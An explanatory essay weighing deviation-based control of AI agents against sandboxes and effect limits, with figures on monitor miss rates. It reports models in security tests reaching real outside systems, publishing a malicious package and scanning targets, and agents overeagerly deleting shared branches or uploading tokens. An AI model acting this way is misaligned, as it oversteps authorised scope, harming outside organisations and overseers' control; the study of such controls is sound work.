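# The usefulness cost of restricting capable AI agents to known procedures

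## What it means to hold an agent to known procedures

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to complete a task over many steps. An organisation that gives an agent access to its computers can lower the risk by letting it act only in ways that people already know, and by blocking or checking anything else it tries. This makes the agent less useful. Some unfamiliar actions are harmful, but others solve the problem better than the known procedure does, and a control based only on familiarity stops both.

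A *known procedure* is a sequence or set of actions that people have written down, approved or seen often enough to treat as normal. A *deviation* is an action or sequence of actions that does not match any known procedure. *Deviation-based control* means blocking an agent's deviations, flagging them or sending them for approval.

### Agents and fixed programs

A fixed program carries out steps that its author chose in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes "workflows", in which prewritten code decides when to call the model and which tools to run, from "agents", in which the model directs its own process. An agent's model receives a task and a set of tools (run a command, open a file, query a database), picks one, reads the result and picks again, until it finishes or hits a limit such as a maximum number of steps. Microsoft advertises its Azure SRE Agent, which repairs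 cloud services, by contrasting it with a script. According to Microsoft's *execute mitigations*, a script runs the same action whatever the context, while the agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another.

Deciding how much of this freedom to grant is separate from deciding how capable the model should be. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out that a very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

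### A failing data job

Suppose a company loads each day's sales into a reporting database overnight. One night the job fails, and the company assigns an agent to repair it. The company's written procedure is to restart the job and, if it fails again, restore the database from the latest backup and rerun the job. The agent instead reads the error log and traces the failure to a configuration line that someone changed that afternoon. The line sends the job's output to a customer table that several teams share, and the database rejects the rows because the columns don't match. The agent corrects the line and the job runs. Neither step of the procedure would have changed that line, so the job would have failed again after both.

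An agent could fix the same error in a harmful way, by deleting the shared table. The job would then create a new table, write its rows and finish without an error, but the other teams would lose their data.

Both repairs are deviations, and the job completes after either one. The correction is also a *novel solution*, meaning a deviation that does the task acceptably and is not in any known procedure.

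An agent deviates from a procedure when it doesn't follow the prescribed steps, even if its answer is correct. *AgentLTL* (2026), which presents a method for checking records of agent runs against a written procedure, describes two runs with identical prompts and the same correct answer, only one of which followed the procedure. Such deviations can be common. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), agents worked on a benchmark modelled on know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that financial firms make. Between 31% and 49% of an agent's correct answers came from runs that used none of the prescribed verification tools. Most of those runs would not count as novel solutions, though, because when a regulator wants the check itself, an agent that gives the right answer without it has not done the task.

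### Five restrictions, from tightest to loosest

The tightest restriction is a fixed workflow, in which ordinary code runs the steps and the model handles only individual ones, such as summarising a log. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account from the company Imprint, explains why a team might want this. The engineer had told an agent to read the last ten messages in a chat channel, look up the proposed code changes linked there, and mark those that colleagues had already merged. The agent usually worked, but it sometimes marked changes that had not been merged, and then nobody looked at them. The remedy was to let a script decide which tools to run and call a model where that helps. The team still starts every workflow with the model in charge and rewrites it as code only where the model proves unreliable or slow.

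In a fixed workflow, the code determines the steps, so the agent cannot choose different ones. On the data job, the script restarts, restores and then pages an engineer, but it never edits the configuration or deletes the table. At most, a good model can note in its log summary that the configuration looks wrong, and only if someone built in a diagnosis step. Fixed workflows can also reduce accuracy on ordinary work. When *One Step at a Time* moved the procedure from the model's instructions into surrounding code, capable models' raw accuracy fell slightly, and accuracy on branching tasks that require looking ahead fell outright.

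An allowlist lets the agent decide the order of its work but restricts the individual actions it can take. It lists the actions that may run without review; in its strict form, any other action fails. The term has long been used in computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *application allowlisting* describes a list of software authorised on a machine "according to a well-defined baseline", and another NIST definition adds a timely process for admitting exceptions.

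Coding agents now ship with such lists. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a setting in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that denies every action that would otherwise trigger a prompt, so the session never waits for a person. OpenAI's *Rules* describes a finer-grained version for its coding agent, Codex. Each rule matches the opening words of a command and either allows the command, prompts the user or forbids it. If several rules match, the strictest applies. Codex also splits simple chains of commands before checking them, so permission for a harmless first command does not extend to a destructive second one.

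An allowlist written from the data job's procedure would contain the commands for restarting and restoring. The configuration edit is not on the list, so it fails, and the agent has to try something else or give up. The deletion also fails if the list is narrow. But if a restore needs the database client, and somebody allowed every command that begins with the client's name, the deletion matches the rule and runs. A list of single actions also does not enforce their order, so it would not stop an agent from breaking the written procedure by restoring the backup without trying a restart first.

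Some systems ask a person to approve an action instead of refusing it outright. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a person decides on most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and only reads run without approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar setting for Codex that automatically runs only read operations known to be safe. Microsoft's *run modes* describes a Review mode in which the Azure agent proposes a repair and waits for someone to press Approve or Deny. Under these settings, any action not cleared in advance counts as a deviation, and that includes much routine work. In Microsoft's example, the agent seeks approval at 3:47 a.m. to restart a service, although a restart had fixed a similar fault before.

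The outcome for the data job depends on who reads the prompt and when. An engineer who sees the configuration edit at nine in the morning can check one line and approve it, but the job is some hours late. The deletion triggers the same kind of prompt. An engineer who knows that other teams use the table will refuse, but one with *alert fatigue*, the decline in a reviewer's attention after many alerts or prompts that proved harmless, may approve it without reading it.

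A detector lets the agent act and compares its behaviour with a record of normal runs. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built one from the order of an agent's past tool calls. They count a path P through the tools as normal only if it passes two tests:

Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P)

Struc(P) holds when the agent calls tools in an order that fits earlier runs, and Sem(P) holds when the steps make sense together. In one example, set in a clinic, an agent fails Struc if it picks a department before looking up the patient's symptoms, and fails Sem if it sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. Either failure is flagged and investigated. Detection can also stop the work, as in *TrajAD* (2026), where the detector halts the agent before its next step.

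Under this definition, an unfamiliar path is abnormal whether it helps or hurts. If the record of past repairs contains only restarts and restores, a run that edits the configuration and a run that deletes a table both fail Struc. Because the check examines completed steps, it may flag the deletion too late to save the table. Much smaller departures also count. *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) examined the logs of a coffee-ordering system in which one agent, handling similar orders, estimated the preparation time in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4. Rare but legitimate work causes the same problem in network security. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) gives the example of monthly maintenance with large file transfers, which sets off an alert if it did not occur while the detector was learning what is normal.

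The loosest restriction applies only during training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for each step according to an overseer's forecast of how useful it would be, and left the step's later results out of its reward. A deviation is then a step whose usefulness the overseer could not foresee, and training gives the agent no reason to learn it. An engineer rating steps on the data job would probably see why reading the log and correcting the line are useful, so the agent has a fair chance of learning the good repair. The engineer would give deleting the table a low rating, whereas training that rewarded only a completed job could have encouraged it. However, the method does not block any step once the agent is at work, so the trained agent could still delete the table.

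All five restrictions govern the agent's steps. An *effect limit* governs what the agent may change or reach and leaves the method to the agent. Products often combine step restrictions with effect limits. OpenAI's Codex has an approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask, and a separate sandbox, which determines what it can touch. By default, the agent can write only in its workspace and has no network access. Microsoft's agent never runs delete commands, even if someone approves them. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to review actions, and many of its default rules concern effects. Anthropic says that edits to ordinary files in the working directory go through without review, but the reviewing model stops the agent from deleting a resource that holds data if the agent did not create it and the user did not name it. If the configuration file were in that directory,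 these rules would allow the good repair and block the bad one.

### Counting the mistakes

One standard meaning of a false positive in security is "incorrectly classifying benign activity as malicious", according to NIST's *False Positive* glossary entry. For deviation-based control, the meaning is slightly wider and covers any harmless action that the control blocks or flags. The flagged configuration edit is a false positive because it did no harm, even though the detector was correct that it departed from past runs.

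Suppose that over a year a company's agents take 10,000 harmless actions and 20 harmful ones.

- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that the control blocks or flags. If it stops 300 of the 10,000, the rate is 3%.
- The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. If 2 of the 20 pass, the rate is 10%.
- The *base rate* is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 20 in 10,020, or about 0.2%. It depends on the agent and its surroundings, and a stricter detector does nothing to change it.
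- *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are harmful. When the base rate is low, precision can be poor even with a control that seldom errs.

Changing a control's settings to reduce one type of error usually increases the other. NIST notes that reducing misses increases false positives in most cases, and that many organisations accept the extra false positives and the work of sorting them.

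### What the restriction costs

The *usefulness cost* is the value that an organisation loses through a restriction. It has several parts, and they fall on different people:

- Blocked good work. The allowlist refuses the configuration edit and the sales figures are missing in the morning.
- Delay. The edit goes through in the end, but only after an engineer wakes up.
- Review time. Someone has to read each prompt or flag, including the harmless ones.
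- Tasks never attempted. A team that knows its agent can only restart and restore will not ask it to diagnose anything, and no log records the request that nobody made.

Counting false positives therefore measures only part of the lost usefulness. A fixed workflow may block no actions and so seem to reduce usefulness very little, but it rules out the configuration fix more thoroughly than any prompt does.

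There are three main views on whether restricting agents to known procedures is worth the lost usefulness. One is that it is, because predictable work that people can check is worth more than an occasional better solution. Another is that organisations should limit what agents can damage and let them choose the method. The third is that organisations should start with few permitted procedures and add more as evidence builds up, much as Microsoft advises customers to watch its agent for two to four weeks and then stop requiring approval for the patterns they consistently approve.

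## The case for keeping agents on known procedures

Some people think holding agents to known procedures is worth the lost usefulness. They argue that an organisation can test such work in advance and check it afterwards, and that most business tasks don't need a new method. Many teams that run agents already restrict them this way.

### What teams do in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that served real users. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and six with pilots, for 30 to 90 minutes each. They also surveyed people who build agents, asking 47 optional questions, and received 306 valid responses. Their main survey results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

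In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, the team had set the sequence of tasks in advance. The agent had some freedom within each task but could not change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automated checks on the results. Among the 60 survey respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for many more steps. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations "deliberately trade capability for controllability".

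The step counts are weaker evidence for this than the interviews. They measure how often a person can intervene, and an agent can take five steps that nobody has seen before. The interviewed teams also limited steps for several reasons: the problems were complex, the agent's plans varied from run to run, and long runs took too long.

Most teams seem to have restricted their agents mainly to make them more reliable, rather than to prevent disasters. The engineer at Imprint did so because the agent sometimes marked the wrong messages. In the survey, 38% of respondents ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top development priority, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. This supports the case for known procedures, because better everyday quality may be enough to justify the restriction, even without counting the harm it prevents. But quality doesn't always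 improve. In *One Step at a Time*, accuracy fell slightly.

Pan and colleagues first looked for participants at large technology companies in their own professional network, then widened the search. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, company policy determined who could take part, and the survey probably over-represents the researchers' contacts. Even if the sample were random, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, because it rests on 60 answers. The study also covered only agents that had reached users, so it cannot show whether freer agents would have done better or worse in the same jobs.

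The figures are also getting out of date, since the teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, and newer models have overtaken all three. The study is good evidence that careful teams chose known procedures in 2025, but it can't show how many would do the same with a current model.

### Knowing what the agent will do

A company can examine a procedure before any agent uses it. On the failed data job, the written procedure has only three possible outcomes: the restart works, the restart fails and the restore works, or both fail. The company can test all three on a copy of the database. An agent that may choose any of ten commands at each of ten steps has ten billion possible sequences. The agent would never try most of these, but nobody can list in advance the ones it would.

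Repeating a procedure also builds a record of how often it causes harm. If it causes harm with probability p each time, the chance of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So after 300 harmless restores, the company can be fairly confident that a restore goes wrong less than 1% of the time, provided that conditions stay much the same. If an agent invents a new repair each night, its record shows how good its judgement is in general, but gives little evidence that tonight's untried repair is safe.

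Known procedures also make auditing simpler. An auditor with a written procedure can compare it with the agent's log line by line, and methods like *AgentLTL* automate the comparison. Each mismatch is a definite finding that the company can follow up. Without a procedure, the auditor needs enough expertise to judge whether each of the agent's choices was reasonable at the time.

The company can also explain a known procedure in advance to the people it affects. This matters because a known procedure can still do damage. Restoring the database from last night's backup may erase whatever other teams have written since, whereas correcting the configuration line would have erased nothing. But teams that share the database can learn about the restore beforehand and object to it or keep their own copies.

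These advantages depend on the procedure behaving the same way each time, and a new model can change how it behaves. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed found that newer models broke workflows built around older ones, and one team kept the old models running alongside the new ones. A company that wants to rely on its tests therefore has to repeat them whenever it changes the model.

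### When nobody can check the result

One of the interviewed teams uses agents to help clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks. It carries out each step by itself, but the order is fixed. According to Pan and colleagues, feedback on this work comes only through real consequences that arrive late, such as financial losses or patients who wait longer for approval.

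If the agent skips the necessity review on one request and fills in the form straight from the patient's file, the form may look just as good. The insurer may refuse the request weeks later for an unrelated reason, or approve it, in which case the team may never learn that the agent skipped the review. On the day the agent fills in the form, a manager who wants to know whether the work is sound can check little besides whether the agent followed the steps.

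A coding agent's work is easier to check because it either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't, and the result comes within minutes. Pan and colleagues call this a rare case and report that most agents have no fast automated signal. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known correct answers. In the survey, 26% of respondents said they had no meaningful baseline to compare their agent with.

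A fixed procedure also makes late feedback more useful. If 1,000 requests go through the same three steps and insurers refuse 80 of them, the company has a refusal rate of 8% for that procedure. It can add a step, send another 1,000 requests through and see whether the rate falls. If the agent picks its own route each time, 1,000 results may be spread over hundreds of routes, with only a few for each. The company would then know how well the agent does overall but not which routes to keep.

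Following a procedure is evidence of sound work only if someone has linked that procedure to good results. Many written procedures are old, and nobody has compared them with alternatives. An agent that follows one will work consistently, but its results may be mediocre.

The insurance team also has evidence besides the procedure. A second model scores its confidence in each answer, and experts review the answers with low scores. Because expert time is expensive, they review only a random sample of the rest. An expert who reads a finished request could, in principle, judge it even if the agent prepared it in an unfamiliar way. But for a request that no expert reads, the team has only the completed steps and the second model's score.

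The argument is therefore strongest for work like insurance approvals and much weaker for work that tests can check. The one team that allowed free exploration fits this pattern, although it is only a single example. Its agent's work goes through automated tests, and mistakes would show up quickly and do little damage.

### Harms that nobody thought to forbid

An organisation could instead let the agent do anything except what a list of rules forbids. The trouble is that people can forbid only the harms they think of. Let H be the set of all harmful actions, F the harmful actions that someone foresaw and forbade, and K the actions that belong to known procedures. Assume that both controls work as intended. They then let through different harms:

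- A list of prohibitions lets through H ∖ F, the harmful actions that nobody foresaw.
- Deviation-based control lets through H ∩ K, the harmful actions that are part of a known procedure.

People can search for harms that known procedures might cause, because they can read the procedures and have watched them run, but they have no such way to search for harms from actions outside those procedures. On the data job, a rule against deleting the shared table would not stop an agent from overwriting it with an empty one. Deviation-based control would stop this even if nobody had imagined it, because overwriting the table isn't part of the procedure.

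This argument works against lists of prohibitions, but not against every limit on effects. A rule that the agent may write only in one directory blocks all writes outside it, including those nobody imagined. The unforeseen harms it doesn't prevent are those that happen inside the directory.

In several incidents in 2026, agents did harm by routes their operators had not planned. The best documented come from Anthropic's capture-the-flag security tests, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case and gave the cause. The instructions told the model it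 was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model accessed a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations in the first disclosure had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or of stolen or exposed sensitive data.

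The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, though this time the testers had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

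In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was working on an ordinary health research task when it accessed non-public data on a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. The company said that the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and accessed no personal health records.

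OpenAI later named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The political consequences were larger than the direct ones. OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised at a parliamentary inquiry, and the government set up a task force to investigate and began considering new regulation.

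In all of these cases, people had given the agent a legitimate task, and the harm came from how the agent carried it out. Anthropic attributes its own incidents and the British one partly to poor operational security. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes them to the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. If a model will harm outsiders to finish an exercise, an organisation has good reason not to let it choose its own methods.

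### Did the incidents call for procedures or for better limits?

These incidents don't by themselves favour known procedures, because the agents also went past limits on what they were supposed to reach. Anthropic's test models were supposed to have no internet connection, and a working barrier would have stopped all four incidents, whatever methods the models used. On Anthropic's account, the misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models had no barrier to escape from, although Alspach wrote that they "managed to escape". The British test allowed internet access by design, so the scope of the test was the only limit, and the model ignored it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed government websites in Australia in ways they were not authorised to.

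Xinhua reported that Anthropic suspended every cyber evaluation that could reach the public internet, and Anthropic notes that the UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Both remedies limit what a model can reach without restricting the methods it uses.

The security tests were meant to find out whether a model could discover its own way to the protected data, so making it follow a known procedure would have defeated that purpose. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it ships with released models. The nine runs out of 43 are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent in an accounts department would do something similar.

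The incidents do support using deviation-based control alongside effect limits, though this is weaker than the claim that agents should keep to known procedures whatever other limits are in place. An effect limit can be missing for months without anyone noticing. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, and the company found it only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for others, and the first pass flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. Even if someone has left the network open by mistake, an agent that can only restart a job and restore a database cannot scan 9,000 outside machines. Deviation-based control would thus give an organisation a second safeguard that doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

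### Training a model to fail instead of improvising

A company can also try to build a preference for known rules into the model. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. It sets boundaries for the behaviour of models Microsoft develops itself, according to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. The code, a 37-page draft, is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

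Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the code, a model must accept shutdown, and if it cannot finish a task within the rules, it must fail the task instead of working around them.

This restricts a model less than keeping it to known procedures does. If the only rule on the data job were that the agent must not delete shared data, the agent could correct the configuration line. If the rule were to restart, restore and do nothing else, the agent would have to report failure and leave the line alone, even if it knew the correction would work. The code becomes a form of deviation-based control only when an organisation writes its procedures as binding rules.

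Failing openly has some value of its own. An engineer who reads that the restart and the restore both failed knows that the job still needs attention and can ask the agent what it found in the log, whereas a report of success would give the engineer no reason to look for a missing table.

Still, the code only states how Microsoft wants its models to behave. THE Journal reported that the company had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows yet how reliably a model trained on it would stop. That matters because in the security tests, Mythos 5 went beyond its stated scope in nine of its 43 runs.

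### How much routine work loses

Supporters of known procedures also say that the restriction makes agents only slightly less useful, because most commercial work is routine. For example, a clinic that sends hundreds of similar requests to insurers mainly wants them done quickly and correctly, and gains little from a new way to fill in the form.

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of respondents with deployed agents said they built them to raise productivity, and 72% to save people's working hours. Several interviewed teams reported that agents that took minutes over a task were still ten times faster than people. Of the respondents who had compared their agent with other software or with human workers, 83% preferred the agent. Most of the interviewed teams used fixed sequences, so agents can evidently be worth having without much freedom. When a task doesn't fit the procedure, the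 company can pass it to a person, who would have done it before the company had the agent.

But routine work makes the restriction less valuable as well as less costly. Suppose that a free agent would deviate on a share d of its tasks. A share s of those deviations do harm, with an average loss of L. The others improve on the procedure by an average of b. Per task, the restriction avoids a loss of d·s·L and gives up a gain of d·(1 − s)·b. It is worthwhile when

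s·L > (1 − s)·b, or equivalently s > b / (b + L).

The share d cancels out, so the threshold for restricting the agent doesn't depend on how routine the work is. If a harmful deviation does 200 times as much harm as a good one does good, the restriction is worthwhile once more than about one deviation in 200 is harmful. Time spent reviewing flagged actions would raise that threshold. If a single harmful deviation could ruin a company, it might still accept a restriction that loses a little on average, much as it buys insurance.

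The survey also can't show that most commercial work is routine. It covers only the jobs that companies have already given to agents, and they may have picked routine jobs because a restricted agent can do them. Pan and colleagues suggest that teams build agents to save time partly because time is easy to measure, while benefits that are harder to measure remain underexplored. A company's logs can also make its work look more routine than it is, because they leave out the tasks that nobody gives a restricted agent.

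## The case for limiting effects and leaving the method to the agent

Restricting an agent to known procedures is worthwhile when its harmful deviations would do more damage in total than its useful ones would do good. Supporters of limiting effects would rather reduce the damage. Suppose a harmful deviation loses 200 times what a useful one gains, and a backup made just before each risky step cuts that to four times. The restriction is then worthwhile only if more than one deviation in five is harmful, instead of one in 200, and few companies would keep an agent that did harm so often.

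Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of an agent into how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. The company has therefore put most of its engineering effort into limiting what its agents can reach.

### Unfamiliar actions and harmful ones

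In the failed data job, a rule against destroying shared data would stop the agent from deleting the table but let it correct the configuration line, whereas a rule against deviating from known procedures would prevent both.

Familiar actions can also do harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that deletes old build files and recompiles the program. In one project it deletes only files that the next build recreates, but in another, whose build script defines the clean-up differently, it deletes the source code and its history. A list of familiar commands would probably allow it in both projects.

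Bayes' rule shows how much a deviation reveals:

odds of harm after a deviation = odds of harm before × P(deviation | harmful) / P(deviation | harmless)

Suppose that 20 of an agent's 10,020 actions are harmful, and that it deviates from the known procedure in 90% of its harmful actions and 30% of its harmless ones. That makes 18 harmful deviations and 3,000 harmless ones. A deviation triples the odds that an action is harmful, but more than 99% of deviations are harmless. An effect such as deleting data that the agent did not create should be a better sign of harm, because harmless work seldom involves it.

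*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are, and applied a guard based on these classes to recorded agent runs. In all 29 runs where they could trace an attack to a particular action, the guard required approval for that action. A simpler rule that only separated reading from writing did so in 18. Twenty-nine attacks is a small sample, but the guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

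### Sandboxes and what they cost

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent's programs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox needs both file isolation, which limits the directories an agent can change, and network isolation, which limits the servers it can contact. An agent could send private files elsewhere without network isolation, and it could escape the sandbox and reach the network anyway without file isolation. Inside the boundary, the agent can work largely without asking for permission, and Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

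An administrator has to maintain the boundary by configuring each new tool or service. Approving a web domain permits everything an agent can do there, so the administrator has to know what each approved service offers. Isolation can also interfere with other safeguards. Anthropic's corporate customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine that contained the agent.

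Sandboxes also make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under a strict policy that allowed only listed network addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under the policy, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by between 16% and 167%.

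Under the policy, 82 of the 89 tasks were still possible. The benchmark's own solution worked for 50 of them, and Davidovich and colleagues wrote a compliant solution for the other 32. The remaining seven tasks required something the policy forbade. Agents' success rate fell little on the 50 tasks, but on the 32 it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, because agents had to find another method and often ran out of time or got it wrong. An allowlist built from the benchmark's solutions would have ruled out all 32, since it would have contained no method that worked for them. The agents also didn't know about the policy in advance and saw only ordinary error messages when it blocked them, so clearer refusals might have reduced the loss.

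### Making mistakes reversible

Version control stores successive versions of files, so people can see and undo an agent's changes, but only those it recorded. Claude Code's checkpoint feature can restore files, but according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, it tracks only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools, not those made by shell commands. It also doesn't cover files on remote or network drives. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) also captures changes made by shell commands, because it saves a snapshot in a hidden repository whenever a step modifies files.

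Outside the file system, undoing an action is harder. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of action:

- *Reversible* actions leave no trace once undone, such as clearing a draft.
- *Compensatable* actions have lasting effects that a second action can offset, as when a correction follows a mistaken message.
- *Irreversible* actions, such as settling a payment, allow neither.

Engineers can make some actions reversible by preparing beforehand. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool has a part that runs first and saves whatever a later reversal would need. Before deleting a database, for example, it copies the structure and all the rows, which nobody could reconstruct after the deletion. This is extra work for every tool, and few developers seem to have done it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

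A saved copy also helps only if someone notices the mistake. Wu and colleagues tested a system that showed an agent which files had changed after each command and let it undo the changes. They gave the agent 102 tasks in which a tool did its job but also destroyed a file. The agent undid something in 66 runs. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

*Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. Some Claude Code users have reached the same view. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who lets the agent do most things unattended but not send emails or chat messages to other people.

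### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines effect limits with a model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends broader rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code.
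2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run without review, because people can inspect them through version control.
3. A classifier, which is a second AI model, reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast check answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to a slower check, in which the same model reasons about the same material before deciding. Both checks use more than twenty default rules about effects, such as permanently destroying data, sending internal data outside, weakening security or changing shared resources that the agent did not create.

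Anthropic wanted above all to catch *overeager* actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Agents at the company had deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to run migrations on a production database. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. Engineers delete branches and cancel jobs every day, so a detector that flagged only unusual commands might have missed these actions.

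The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool outputs because they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

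When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. On the data job, an agent that tried to delete the shared table would get a refusal and could go back to the error log, where it might find the configuration line. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

### What the March 2026 tests found

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

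| | Harmless real actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it can reduce false positives but not misses. Here it cut false positives by a factor of about 21, but about 2.6 times as many overeager actions got through.

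The 17% figure comes from about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls auto mode an improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Few people may review that carefully, since the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did in a later Anthropic study of 1,053 testers. The March figures also describe an early version. By November, auto mode was the default in most sessions, and its classifier used a newer model and a much longer list of rules.

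### What a false block costs

Consider a session in which the classifier reviews 200 harmless actions. With the first check alone, the expected number of false blocks is 200 × 0.085 = 17. With both checks it is 200 × 0.004 = 0.8. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Even at 0.4%, more than half of such sessions would contain a false block. If each false block forced the agent to start the task again, it would need about 307 actions on average to get through 200 in a row without a block, which is over 50% more work. If the agent only had to retry the blocked action, it would need about 201. With the first check alone, retries would add about 19 actions, whereas an agent that had to start again each time would practically never finish.

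Errors are probably not independent. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so some sessions will have many false blocks and others none. Administrators can reduce false blocks by listing the repositories, storage and domains that their organisation trusts, but this is another form of upkeep. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 contained a refusal, whether correct or mistaken. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce that figure with only about 26 reviewed actions per session. Gusto's sessions may be short, or its refusals may cluster.

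Retrying after a refusal helps only if another permitted route exists. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent tried to update a database with the project's usual command, which would also have deleted three tables. Their system blocked the command and gave the reason. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the script that performed the update. If an allowlist had permitted only the usual command, the agent would have had nothing else to try. Refusing an action and letting the agent retry therefore works better with limits on effects than with fixed procedures.

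### Does auto mode still punish deviations?

Auto mode's classifier considers what the user authorised as well as an action's effects. Anthropic instructs it that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized" until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up branches, for example, does not authorise deleting them in bulk. Critics can fairly say that this restricts agents to the request instead of to a procedure. The classifier may still block a good solution that the user did not request.

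Anthropic tried leaving the user's messages out of the classifier's input. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. Whether a deletion is harmful often depends on whether the owner of the deleted material wanted it gone, which can't be determined from the effect alone.

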